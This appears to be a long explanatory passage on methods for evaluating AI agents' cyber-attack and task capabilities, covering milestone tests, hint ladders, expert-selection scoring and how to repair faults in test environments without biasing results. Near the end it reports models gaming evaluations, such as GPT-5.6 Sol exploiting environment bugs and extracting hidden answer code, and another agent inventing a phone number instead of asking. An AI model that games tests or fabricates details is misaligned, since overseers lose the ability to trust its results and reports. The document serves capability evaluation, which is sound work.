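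So the same 40 failures cover more than eighteen times as many attempts if the defenders reset the intruder every time. By the same calculation, evaluators would need about 200 failures at each milestone instead of ten to cover 185 attempts by an agent that keeps its progress. The difference grows with the number of attempts. For a million attempts and a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues find that about 1,200 failures are enough if each failure erases all progress, compared with about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. The number needed is in between for an agent that keeps its progress only at certain points, such as after the second of four milestones.

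Evaluators therefore need to decide which rule fits the threat. In a range like TLO, which has no active defenders, an agent that fails a step loses little except tokens and can try again from where it is. An attacker on a guarded network might lose access but keep what he has learned about the network, which would make his second attempt easier than his first. If evaluators don't know what an attacker would lose by failing, the smaller number is safer.

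Even the smaller number depends on several assumptions. It holds only if the evaluators fixed the number of runs in advance and the runs at each milestone were independent, with the same chance of success. The agent must also be unable to skip a milestone or find another route, which the ten-task test gives good reason to doubt. The number applies only to attempts that resemble the runs in the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker who gives the agent ten times as many tokens per try.

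The test of prepared states also can't verify the transport assumption from the previous section, that nothing in an agent's history ever gives it a better chance at a milestone than it had in the test. The assumption would fail if an agent learned from its failures, or if an occasional good plan helped it at every stage. If such a hidden factor let an agent pass every milestone in one campaign out of 50 and none in the rest, tests with fresh agents would produce ten failures at each of the four milestones about 45% of the time. Yet the agent would have a 2% chance of completing the task in its first four attempts, twice the 1% limit. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore present their limits as conditional calculations, not as findings about the Gemini models.

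## Giving hints and measuring how much they helped

If an agent fails every restart of a stage, more restarts may only produce more failures, and a hint can be more informative. An agent that succeeds after someone tells it to look at the other file was probably close to solving the stage, while one that fails even when given half the solution is far from solving it. Evaluators have to describe the help precisely so that readers can judge how much of the success belongs to the agent.

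### A ladder of help

Suppose a public library has a program that is meant to email members at nine in the morning on the day before a book is due. If the clocks change during the loan, the email arrives an hour early or late, because the program calculates the sending time using the clock setting on the day of borrowing. An agent has to find and fix the fault. If it gets stuck, a person can give it more or less help.

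| Rung | Example | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A neutral prompt | "Please continue with whatever step you think best." | Everything |
| 2. The place | "Look again at how the program works out when to send a reminder." | Find the cause, choose a correction and write it |
| 3. The approach | "Check how the program handles daylight saving time." | Choose a correction and write it |
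| 4. The next step | "Use the clock setting for the day of the reminder, not the day of borrowing." | Write the correction and test it |
| 5. The step itself | The evaluator corrects the code and tells the agent. | Test the program and finish the job |

The rung at which an agent first succeeds suggests what it was missing. An agent that needs only to be told where the fault is can diagnose it but had trouble finding it. One that needs rung 5 may understand the problem but be unable to write the code. Rung 5 is close to a restart from a prepared state, except that the agent keeps its transcript, including its failed attempts.

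The rungs are ordered by how much they give away, but the steps between them aren't equal. Pointing to the right file in a three-file program gives away very little, while pointing to the right machine in a network of 20 may be most of the work. The same hint can also help two agents by different amounts, since an agent already reading the right function gains nothing from rung 2.

### Writing, giving and logging the hints

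Evaluators should write the hints for each stage before the first run. Someone who improvises hints reacts to what the agent is doing, and those reactions can tell the agent whether it is right. Saying "yes, go on" when the agent is about to edit the right function confirms its guess, and even "keep looking" tells it that it hasn't yet found the cause. Writing the hints in advance also ensures that every agent gets the same help. It also helps to have a second person read them, because an author who knows the answer can easily give it away in a question that seems vague, such as "Have you thought about daylight saving time?" when daylight saving time is the cause of the bug.

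Hints written in advance don't fit every run. If the agent replaces the old scheduling code with its own, a hint about the old function no longer applies. The expert can then write a new hint at the same rung, but she should mark it as improvised so that the evaluators can report those runs separately.

Evaluators should start with a hint from the lowest rung, to find the least help that is enough. But an agent that reaches rung 4 has already received three hints and used more tokens, either of which may have contributed to its success. Evaluators who saved a checkpoint where the agent got stuck can avoid this problem by restoring several copies and giving each one a hint from a different rung, with the same budget. They can also include a copy that gets no hint, as in the controlled tests described in a later section.

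The log should contain the exact words of each hint, who gave it, when, and what the agent was doing at the time. A summary such as "one general hint" isn't enough, because readers can't judge for themselves whether the hint was general.

### Task-based probing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used improvised hints when it needed an answer quickly. It often has only a short time with a new model before release. In this method, which Ghanem calls task-based probing, experts choose a hard cyber task and work with the model to see what it takes to get it to solve the task. AISI chose this name because the more common term, "red teaming", has come to mean too many things.

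The expert can put a fixed series of questions to the model, attempt the challenge herself and consult the model along the way, or steer the agent between tool calls while it does the work. AISI mostly used the third approach at the time of the talk, in early 2025. Success with that approach shows that the agent can act on the expert's advice, whereas success when the expert does the work shows that the model is a useful adviser to someone with her skills.

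Because the result is only qualitative, experts might decide that a model is worrying enough to deserve more rigorous testing, but they can't estimate its success rate. That is reasonable for a quick check, and evaluators could build on it by rewriting the suggestions that worked as a ladder of hints and testing them in new runs that nobody steers.

### Two benchmarks from 2024

Two early benchmarks included help in their design. They tested models far weaker than current ones, so their scores are of historical interest, but evaluators still face the same design choices.

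*AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 33 penetration-testing tasks, in which the agent attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to find its weaknesses. Twenty-two tasks covered the basics of a cybersecurity course, and 11 used publicly known vulnerabilities in real software. The researchers ran GPT-4o in two modes. In the autonomous mode, the agent received the goal and worked alone. In the assisted mode, a person divided the goal into sub-tasks and gave them to the agent one at a time. The agent worked on each sub-task alone and then wrote a report, which the person read before choosing the next one.

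| Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with a person's help |
|---|---|---|
| 22 basic tasks | 27% | 59% |
| 11 realistic tasks | 9% | 73% |
| All 33 | 21% | 64% |

Help made the most difference on the realistic tasks. A standard security tool contains a working attack for every vulnerability in that group, so the agent mainly had to work out which one applied and configure the tool. The agent completed the initial investigation of the target in only 55% of these tasks on its own, but identified the vulnerability in all of them with help. The person probably supplied direction more than technical skill.

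Some of the threefold improvement may have come from clearing the agent's memory rather than from the person's knowledge. Whenever a sub-task ended, the software emptied the agent's memory and left it with only its report. Gioacchini and colleagues think this helped by removing useless text. The software didn't do this for the autonomous agent, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from clearing the memory. A third mode, in which the agent set its own sub-tasks and cleared its memory after each one, would have separated the two effects.

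The paper's sample instructions also vary widely in how much they reveal. One just tells the agent to find the flag. Another names the user account it should take over. A third tells the agent that it has made a mistake with a particular technique and still lacks full control of the machine, which an unaided agent would have to notice itself. Counting the instructions would give all three equal weight.

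Even with help, the agent failed 12 of the 33 tasks. In one, it found the weak point but kept trying the wrong kind of attack.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, wrote their guidance beforehand. They took 40 challenges from professional capture-the-flag competitions and divided each into subtasks, which are questions with short answers. In unguided mode, the agent gets only the overall goal. In subtask mode, it gets the questions in order, and the last one asks for the flag. The benchmark produces three scores:

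- Unguided performance is 1 if the agent finds the flag without the questions and 0 if it doesn't.
- Subtask-guided performance is 1 if the agent finds the flag after working through the questions and 0 if it doesn't.
- Subtask performance is the share of the questions that the agent answers correctly.

The first two scores have the same goal, so the difference between them measures how much the questions helped. Without the questions, the best of the eight models tested could solve only challenges that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes. The hardest challenge had taken the fastest team almost 25 hours.

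Questions can give away as much as hints. In one example, GPT-4o had to say which file contained a certain weakness and got it wrong. The next question named the file. GPT-4o answered that question and the remaining two correctly, scoring four out of five on the subtasks and getting full marks for the flag. In an unguided run, the same error might have caused it to fail. Each question also has its own turn limit, so an agent given five questions may get more turns in total than an agent given none.

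In Cybench, every model gets hints with the same wording, which makes comparisons fairer than in AutoPenBench. But an agent in subtask mode gets all the questions whether it needs them or not, so if it finds the flag, nobody knows which question helped. AutoPenBench's helper could in principle have given only as much help as the agent needed, though the result would then have depended on the helper's judgment.

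### Hints in OpenAI's cyber ranges

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a cyber-range test in its system card for the models o3 and o4-mini. A system card is a report that a developer publishes about the testing of a new model. One of the two ranges imitated the network of a small online shop, and the other was an easier exercise with only two machines. OpenAI tested every model under three conditions:

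- **Normal:** the model gets the goal and a key for logging in to its first machine.
- **With Hints:** it also gets a rough plan for reaching the goal.
- **With Solver Code:** it gets part of a program that solves the task.

No model solved either range in the Normal or With Hints condition. With the solver code, o3 and o4-mini solved both with fairly high accuracy. The hints still helped. They identified the relevant parts of the network and roughly what order to deal with them in. On the shop network, both models used them to pass several milestones before getting stuck at a point that they got past with the solver code.

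A rough plan covers the second and third rungs of the ladder for the whole task, and solver code is close to the fifth. OpenAI tested nothing in between, so the results show only that the models needed more than a plan and no more than partial code. A hint about the one step where they stalled would have narrowed this down. How much a hint helps also depends on whether the agent can use it. On the shop network, the older models struggled even with the code, which they didn't always read properly.

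OpenAI also scored the conditions differently. It reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts for Normal and With Hints, but the chance of success in a single attempt for With Solver Code. This made no difference while the scores without code were zero, but it could mislead readers once those scores rise. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts with hints would score 72% on the 12-attempt measure. If the same model succeeded in half its attempts with the code, it would score 50%, and the stronger help would appear to have made it worse.

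The system card for ChatGPT agent, published in July 2025, used the same ranges and conditions. OpenAI explained that the conditions show how much outside help a model needs as well as whether it can complete the task. As before, there were no solutions until the model received the code. OpenAI also pointed out a flaw in its milestone scores. ChatGPT agent identified a user name on the shop's web server more often than the other models did, but probably by guessing, without completing the step that was supposed to reveal it.

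By August 2025, hints had begun to turn some failures into successes. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that gpt-5-thinking solved none of the ranges alone but occasionally solved two of the easier ones with hints. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did better, solving the two-machine exercise twice without help and consistently with hints. It was also the first model to solve the shop network with hints. OpenAI suggests that the larger model did worse because it typically stopped sooner. If so, a neutral prompt to continue, the lowest level of help, might have helped it somewhat.

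Evaluators can wrongly conclude that an agent needs a hint if they make too few attempts without one, as the same system card shows. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 of its unaided attempts at the two-machine exercise in July, but when OpenAI made 30 attempts for the August report, one succeeded. An agent with a 1-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 in a row 58% of the time, so ChatGPT agent may already have been able to do the task alone in July.

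OpenAI judged that gpt-5-thinking-mini's results didn't indicate a significant cyber risk, partly because the model needed a lot of help on all but the easiest range. How reassuring this is depends on whether an attacker could give the same help. OpenAI's plan of attack came from people who knew the network. An experienced criminal could certainly write a plan too, but would first have to discover which machines mattered. The result with hints may therefore overstate what such a criminal could do with the model, and the unaided result probably understates it.

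As models improved, tests without hints became informative again. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model must reach a stated objective on a real system without being told where to look or how to attack. The strongest models of 2026 could also finish whole ranges such as TLO without help. Hints remain useful for weaker models and for new ranges that even the best models can't complete.

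### Choosing among the agent's own proposals

The DeepMind team behind the milestone method wanted to quantify help, so it used expert best-of-N when an agent failed every run of a stage. As Højmark and colleagues describe it, at each turn the software samples several possible next messages, for example 16, from the model and sorts them by the probability the model assigns to them. An expert reads down the list and chooses the first one she expects to make progress. The agent carries it out, and the procedure repeats until the agent succeeds or runs out of turns.

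The expert adds no words of her own, so the agent never receives an idea that the model couldn't have produced. But she does contribute her judgment, because she discards the bad proposals. The method measures this contribution in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing the proposal in position i costs

log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

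which comes to 1 bit for the first position, 2.6 for the second, 3.6 for the third and 6.8 for the tenth. The formula assumes in advance that the expert will choose position i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits.

The method then converts the bits back into an estimate of how often the agent would succeed alone. If the expert chooses the first, first and third proposals in a three-step task, the help totals 1 + 1 + 3.6 = 5.6 bits, and the estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%.

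The method has a flaw: it counts at least one bit for every step, however easy. If a task had ten steps so trivial that every proposal was correct, the expert would take the first proposal each time and contribute nothing. The method would still count ten bits and estimate a success rate of 1 in 1,024, although the agent's real success rate would be 100%.

Højmark and colleagues show that a better conversion from bits to success rates can't solve this. If someone adds a trivial step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end, the bits go up but the real success rate hardly changes. With enough such steps, the easy task will need as many bits as a hard one, even though their success rates are very different. No formula can then recover both rates from the bits alone.

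They also explain the error in terms of importance sampling, a technique for estimating rare events by making them happen more often and then multiplying each result by a weight that corrects for this. Here the expert makes success more common, so the weight should reflect how much less often the agent would have made the same choice alone. If nearly all the proposals at a step are useful, the weight should be close to 1, but the method never uses a weight above 1/2.

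Suppose the proposals appear in random order and the expert always recognizes a useful one. The table gives the average weight for one step under these assumptions and shows where the error arises.

| Share of proposals that are useful | Average weight |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 100% | 50% |

The weight is nearly right on hard steps but only about half of what it should be on easy ones. Long tasks contain many easy steps, so the errors multiply.

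Højmark and colleagues tried the method on the ten tasks from their test of milestones, with three assisted runs of each. In the simplest task, the agent submits the number 1, then repeatedly doubles it and submits the result, for eight submissions in total. The agent succeeded in 96% of its unaided runs, but expert best-of-N estimated 0.4%. The formula gives this estimate if the expert takes the first proposal eight times in a row, since eight bits correspond to 1 in 256. The method gave a higher estimate, 0.8%, to a programming task that the agent completed only 3% of the time, so it failed even to rank the tasks by difficulty.

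The expert may also have to read many proposals, up to 480 in a run of 30 messages with 16 proposals each. The results are hard to reproduce because another expert might choose differently, and the method gives a single number without a margin of error. Its main strength is that it can uncover behavior too rare to appear in ordinary runs, without predefined milestones. Evaluators can use it to show that an agent can reach the goal when an expert chooses well among its proposals, as long as they ignore the success rate it implies.

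### The Expert Completion Ratio

The same researchers suggested an alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio. The model again makes several proposals at each step, but the expert counts how many of them would make progress before choosing the best one. If 9 of 10 are useful at the first step, 10 of 10 at the second and 3 of 10 at the third, the estimated success rate is 0.9 × 1 × 0.3, or 27%. This is the milestone method with every message treated as a milestone. A trivial step now barely lowers the estimate. However, the researchers allow for a slight chance of failure at each step even if all ten proposals are useful, so eight perfect steps give 98.4%, their estimate for the doubling task.

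The method depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that a proposal without visible progress never leads to success. But an agent may take a wrong turn and correct itself later, so the estimate will tend to be too low, and more so as agents get better at noticing their mistakes. The second is that all useful proposals lead to equally good positions. Because the expert always continues from the best one, later steps may look easier than they would be for an agent alone, which pushes the estimate up. The two errors may partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so reliably.

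The table compares both methods with the share of 100 unaided runs that reached the right final answer.

| Task | Unaided success | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script | 40% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 25% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
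| Scavenger hunt in folders | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Food sales | 95% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Fibonacci number | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

On average, the Expert Completion Ratio differed from the unaided rate by about 20 percentage points, while expert best-of-N differed from it by 55. The comparison even slightly favors expert best-of-N, because the researchers left its failed runs out of the average but counted the Expert Completion Ratio's failed runs as zero. With only three runs per task, one failure lowers the estimate by a third, which might explain some of the larger gaps.

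The Expert Completion Ratio is clearly better than expert best-of-N, but it isn't accurate enough to rely on. Its estimate for the freon task was about a quarter of the true rate. On the same ten tasks, multiplying the stage success rates gave estimates that were off by an average of only 14 points, and no expert had to read every message. The Expert Completion Ratio is therefore most worth trying on tasks that don't divide into milestones. None of the ten tasks was one where the agent almost never succeeds, which is the kind that matters most for safety. The researchers expected their method to do better than expert best-of-N on those tasks too, but they hadn't yet tested this.

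### Counting hints, hours and money

Evaluators who don't need to estimate an unaided success rate can measure the help more simply, by recording the number of hints, the highest rung and the time the expert spent. These measures can rank the same runs differently, as in the three invented runs below, all of which reached the goal.

| Run | Hints | Highest rung | Expert's time |
|---|---|---|---|
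| A | 6 | 1 (neutral prompt) | 3 minutes |
| B | 1 | 3 (approach) | 1 minute |
| C | 1 | 5 (the step itself) | 40 minutes |

Run A received the most hints but needed the least expertise, since a short script could have sent all six prompts. Run B took the least time, but perhaps only because the expert already knew the answer. Someone new to the problem might have needed two days to find the same hint. Evaluators should therefore report the number of hints at each rung, the time taken, and what the expert knew beforehand.

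Pricing the expert's work in money lets evaluators add it to the cost of running the agent. METR reviewed such measures in a July 2026 note. One is the cost of reaching a fixed score. METR says that the costs should ideally include everything, not just the model's computing or the human's time. A related measure, cost-of-pass, divides the cost of one attempt by its probability of success, which gives the average cost of a success if each attempt is independent.

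Cost-of-pass was designed for comparing models or people working separately, but dividing the cost of an attempt by its success rate also works for assisted runs. If an unaided attempt costs $100 and succeeds 4% of the time, a success costs $2,500 on average. If adding an hour of an expert's time at $150 raises the success rate to 50%, an attempt costs $250 and a success costs $500. If the expert would need 20 hours to do the whole job herself, at a cost of $3,000, the agent alone saves her little, but working with it cuts the cost to a sixth of that. An attacker deciding whether to use the agent would care more about this difference than about the agent's unaided success rate.

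The result depends on whose time the evaluators count. If the expert's hints draw on weeks spent building the test, charging only for her hours during the run greatly understates the cost of her help. METR mentions GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work, as an example of fuller accounting. GDPval's speed and cost measures include the time experts spend reviewing the model's work and redoing it where necessary. METR also warns that many measures based on comparison with humans stop being useful once a person and an agent together always beat a person alone.

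### Assisted evaluation

Another approach is to set a target success rate and find the least help the agent needs to reach it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls this an assisted evaluation. Evaluators first run the agent on the task without user involvement. If the agent falls short of the target, they rerun it with increasing involvement until it succeeds often enough. They then use logs of what the users did to assign a level of autonomy based on the kind of involvement the agent needed.

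The method works well with a ladder of hints. For the library's email program, evaluators might set the threshold at seven successes in ten runs. If the agent succeeds once without help, twice with a neutral prompt, three times when told where the problem is and eight times when told what approach to take, it needs rung 3. The evaluators also learn that the agent can write the correction once it knows the cause, but needs help with the diagnosis.

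Starting from no involvement every time is expensive, and the paper's example takes five rounds. To save money, the paper suggests that evaluators start at the level of help they expect the agent to need, then try less help if it succeeds and more if it fails. This shortcut assumes that more help never makes an agent worse, which is usually reasonable, but a detailed hint could distract an agent from a good plan of its own.

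Chance can also end the search too early. An agent with a true success rate of 65% has about a one in four chance of succeeding in at least eight of ten runs, and so passing an 80% threshold. The agent gets another chance to be lucky at every level of the search, which makes agents look more autonomous than they are. Evaluators can guard against this by repeating the runs at the level where the search stopped and reporting only the new results.

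The paper recommends measuring how much involvement an agent requests to complete the task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, repeats this recommendation and adds that testing capability alone is not enough, since autonomy is different from capability. But an agent may request less help than it needs, like the one that invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one. It may also request help with something it could have done alone. Answering every request measures how often the agent asks, so to find the least help it needs, evaluators have to refuse some requests and see whether it can still complete the task.

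## Repairing faults in the test environment

Sometimes an agent is stuck because the test itself is broken, and no hint can fix that. A server it needs may have crashed, or the grading program may have stopped with an error. Evaluators who score such a run as a failure blame the agent for a fault in the test. But if they repair everything that stops an agent, they also remove obstacles it should have dealt with itself.

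### When a repair is fair

Evaluators can ask three questions about an obstacle:

1. Would it also stop a competent person who had the same tools and access?
2. Would the agent meet the same obstacle in the real setting?
3. Is getting around it part of the skill that the test measures?

A repair is fair if the obstacle it removes would stop a competent person, wouldn't exist in the real setting and is unrelated to the skill the evaluation measures. The table applies this rule to four common obstacles.

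| Obstacle | Repair it if | Leave it if |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed server | The computer that hosts the range ran out of memory | The agent set the server up badly |
| Expired login | The evaluators' own delays made it expire | It would expire just as soon in a real network |
| Misleading error message | The scaffold replaces the real message with a wrong one | The target's software really produces that message |
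| Human-verification page | The page is broken and rejects correct answers | The page works and real users see it too |

Sometimes the agent causes a server failure. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on making agents more reliable, describes an agent that starts a web server inside a tool session. The server stops when the session closes, so the grading program finds nothing running. A competent person would have started the server so that it kept running. If an agent crashes its target with a clumsy attack, a real company would probably restart the machine, so the evaluators could restart it too, after a realistic delay that is the same for every run.

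Misleading error messages are common in real software, and working out what went wrong despite them is a large part of debugging. Evaluators should usually leave these messages unfixed.

The human-verification page is the most debatable case. A person would pass it in seconds, so by the rule it isn't a fault. However, a list of task bugs METR published in 2024 includes services that detect bot-like behavior and block the agent. Counting this as a bug makes sense if a task's difficulty is measured by how long it takes people, who don't face this obstacle. It makes less sense in a test of what an agent could do alone, because real services would block it too. In a test of misuse, a person can solve the page for the agent, as the first CRUX team was willing to do, but this should be counted as an intervention.

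### METR's spurious and real failures

The list was part of METR's guidance on finding out what a model can do, which sorted failures into three groups. Spurious failures, such as those caused by a bug that cuts off the task instructions, are unrelated to the model's underlying ability and have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs have an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on others. For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks every step too carefully, but telling it to check less could make it careless on other tasks.

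METR told evaluators to correct every spurious failure in the final test. They could fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and continue from there, or count the run as a success. They could use a separate set of practice tasks to try to reduce real failures, but could not correct any that remained in the final test.

These spurious failures include refusals and runs where the agent gives up with most of its budget left, as well as faults in the environment. METR wanted to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, for instance by someone who had stolen and retrained it. Even for that purpose, counting a blocked run as a success is generous, since the agent might have failed at a later step. METR presented the guidance as informed guesses and had not yet used it in a full evaluation.

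METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its more recent practice. Staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and adjust for spurious failures. They then run each task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. In theory this takes a day, but METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards, people review runs that may have succeeded by cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Adjusting on the practice tasks is safer than adjusting on the test set, when evaluators might choose changes according to how well the model is doing.

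### From pause to repair

When a fault does appear during a run, evaluators can follow these steps:

1. Pause the agent between tool calls, along with any clock that counts against its budget.
2. Save the environment and the agent as they are, including the fault.
3. Diagnose the fault in a copy.
4. Make the smallest change that removes it.
5. In another copy, run a reference solution (a known way of completing the task) to confirm that the task is solvable.
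6. Resume the run or start it again, and log what changed.

The most visible problem in a failed run may not be the one that caused the failure. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests agents on laboratory experiments, attributes each failed run to its "first decisive error", the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. Suppose an agent locks itself out of a network and a server crashes an hour later. Restarting the server won't save the run, because the agent's mistake had already made success impossible.

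If the cause is unclear, evaluators can compare runs with and without the fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does this by adding faults to the environment while keeping the model and task the same. One run without the fault isn't enough, because agents vary so much between runs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time.

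Evaluators may also dismiss a familiar error as noise. In August, METR (2026) reported that an attacker had used stolen credentials for three weeks to spend about $600,000 worth of model credits. One reason nobody noticed was that staff were used to strange rate-limit errors, many of them spurious.

Announcing even a small repair can give the agent information about the task. If the evaluators say that the database server is running again, the agent also learns that there is a database server and that it matters. Telling it only that a technical fault has ended reveals less. If the agent never noticed the fault, it may not need to be told.

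*ProbeAgent* (2026) includes a reference solution in every test's definition and validates the test before running an agent on it. After a repair in the middle of a long task, the reference solution has to be run from the state the agent will continue from, since a clean copy might be solvable when that state isn't. Evaluators should also check that the grading program still rejects unfinished work. When Li and colleagues ran this check on SWE-Residual's rebuilt states, they accepted a failing grade only if the tests had run. They dropped nine of the 207 candidate states because they couldn't rebuild, use or grade them properly.

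### Resuming or rerunning

SWE-Residual also has a simple policy for interrupted runs, which applies equally to clean and inherited starting states:

| What happened | What the team did |
|---|---|
| The agent used up its budget without solving the task | Counted a failure |
| The network, the model service or the container failed | Restarted the run from a fresh copy of the same starting state |
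| The grading program failed after the agent had finished | Graded the saved final state again, or repeated the run if that was impossible |

The policy leaves little room for judgment, and the agent never loses credit because of a grading error. But a restarted agent gets a fresh chance at everything it had already done. Suppose an agent solves a task quickly in 40 of 100 runs and struggles for hours before failing in the other 60. An outage interrupts 20 of the struggling runs. If the evaluators replace those with fresh runs, about eight will succeed, raising the measured success rate to about 48%. If they resume the 20 runs from checkpoints instead, all 20 will still fail, and the measured rate will be the correct 40%.

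On DeepSWE, four of the five models in SWE-Residual typically took more steps when starting clean than when continuing inherited work, so their clean runs were probably more exposed to interruptions. This could have slightly widened the gap between the two conditions, but it is unlikely to explain drops of more than 20 points.

When a run cannot be resumed, evaluators can repeat the whole group of runs it belongs to. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) applies this policy to blocks of 25 games. If a technical failure stops a game and it cannot be resumed, the team discards the whole block, including the finished games, and reruns all 25. This happened once, after a computer rebooted. A later study, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), replaced five blocks or batches under the same policy.

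Repeating the whole block works well for an accident like a reboot, which would interrupt some game in almost any block. It doesn't help if each game has its own chance of crashing and the evaluators repeat the block until no game crashes. Blocks full of quick successes are then the most likely to finish without a crash, and the bias is as large as if the evaluators had replaced only the crashed games.

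### Repairing only the failures

A larger bias arises when evaluators look for faults only in the runs that failed. Suppose that a fatal fault occurs in 20 of 100 runs at random, and the agent succeeds in 40% of the other 80, or 32 runs. If the evaluators rerun the 20 without the fault, they can expect eight more successes, for a total of 40 in 100, which is the agent's real success rate.

The 80 unaffected runs also include 48 ordinary failures. An evaluator who reads those logs looking for excuses to rerun them will probably find some, such as a slow server or an instruction that someone could misread. If she reruns half of the 48, she can expect nearly ten more successes. The total rises to about 50 although the agent is no better, because these reruns can turn failures into successes but not the reverse.

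Automatic retries can have the same effect even when no one is looking for excuses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for Inspect, gives the example of a bug in the agent that only certain inputs trigger. If the software retries every run that ends in an error, the agent gets extra attempts at those inputs. The guide advises evaluators to check whether the retried runs have significantly different results from the rest, which they can do because Inspect keeps the original errors in the log.

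Leaving out faulty runs avoids giving agents second chances, but it can bias the result if the faults weren't random. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded infrastructure errors, roughly 27% of the original runs, from its analysis of Terminal-Bench. If an agent succeeded in 40% of the remaining runs, its success rate over all the runs could be anywhere from 29%, if every excluded run would have failed, to 56%, if every one would have succeeded. The paper kept runs in which the agent ran out of time and graded the state the agent left behind. Almost 12% of those runs passed, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a timeout is a failure.

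Missing runs have little effect on the overall result when there are few of them. In the additional experiments in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), only 11 of 2,073 planned runs had no score, which could change the overall success rate by about half a percentage point at most. One of the paper's comparisons counts every unscored run as a failure. Its software retries connection errors only a limited number of times and never automatically repeats an action with serious consequences.

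### Faults that make a task easier

A fault can also help the agent, as in the Zero Energy tests, where a setup error gave the models too much access. Evaluators who inspect only failures will miss such cases.

In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it would complete tasks that take a human expert that long half the time. Staff had reviewed the failed runs and found seven tasks with problems such as ambiguous instructions. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, but METR kept the original as its main result. It called the exclusion "a highly biased procedure" because nobody had looked for similar problems in the successful runs.

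METR checked for cheating with a program that flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. If METR had left out the seven tasks and not counted the 14 runs as failures, it would have reported about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice its main estimate.

By June 2026, a result could depend heavily on how evaluators scored runs in which the model cheated. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours but left no data on several of the most informative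 long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The three questions apply to these faults too. Real networks also have carelessly stored passwords, so using one on a simulated company server may be part of the skill being tested, even if the designers left it there by accident. Readable answers in the grading program exist only in the test, so evaluators should block access to them and rerun the task, because they can't tell from the original run whether the agent could have solved it without them.

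Evaluators can treat successes and failures alike by having the same reviewers read every run, or a random sample of each kind. They can also show reviewers only the part of the log around a suspected fault, without the final result.

### When every model has to run again

If a computer crashes during one run, evaluators need to repeat or resume only that run. But if a repair changes something that every model faced, such as the instructions, the files or the time limit, the old and new results come from different tests. Evaluators then have to rerun every model in the comparison, including those that succeeded, since the fault may have helped them. A mistake in the grading program takes less work to correct, because evaluators can regrade the saved final states, provided the agents didn't see their grades during the run.

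In January, METR (2026) revised its task collection. It updated 53 tasks and removed 15, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. It also added 73 new tasks. METR then produced new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed large changes to the scaffold.

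GPT-5's time horizon was 55% longer on METR's new tasks than on the old ones, while that of one early version of GPT-4 was 57% shorter. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and about 59 times as long on the new ones. If METR had rerun only GPT-5 and kept GPT-4's old result, the ratio would have been about 25, which is wrong for both sets of tasks. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance, so they don't show the effect of the repairs alone. If evaluators can't rerun an older model, they can still publish its old result, but they should label it with the test version and leave it out of the new comparison.

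Evaluators can fix mistakes in the analysis without new runs, but they have to recalculate the results for every model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that one correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Applying it only to the newest model would have made progress look slower than it was.

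### When to stop instead

Some runs aren't worth repairing. If the reference solution still fails after a repair and nobody knows why, evaluators won't be able to interpret a later failure by the agent. If the only available repair would reveal part of the solution, they can report how far the agent got before the fault, or continue and count the change as a hint. If new faults keep appearing, it is better to fix the test and start all the runs again. Inspect can stop an evaluation automatically when the share of runs ending in errors exceeds a limit the evaluators set beforehand.

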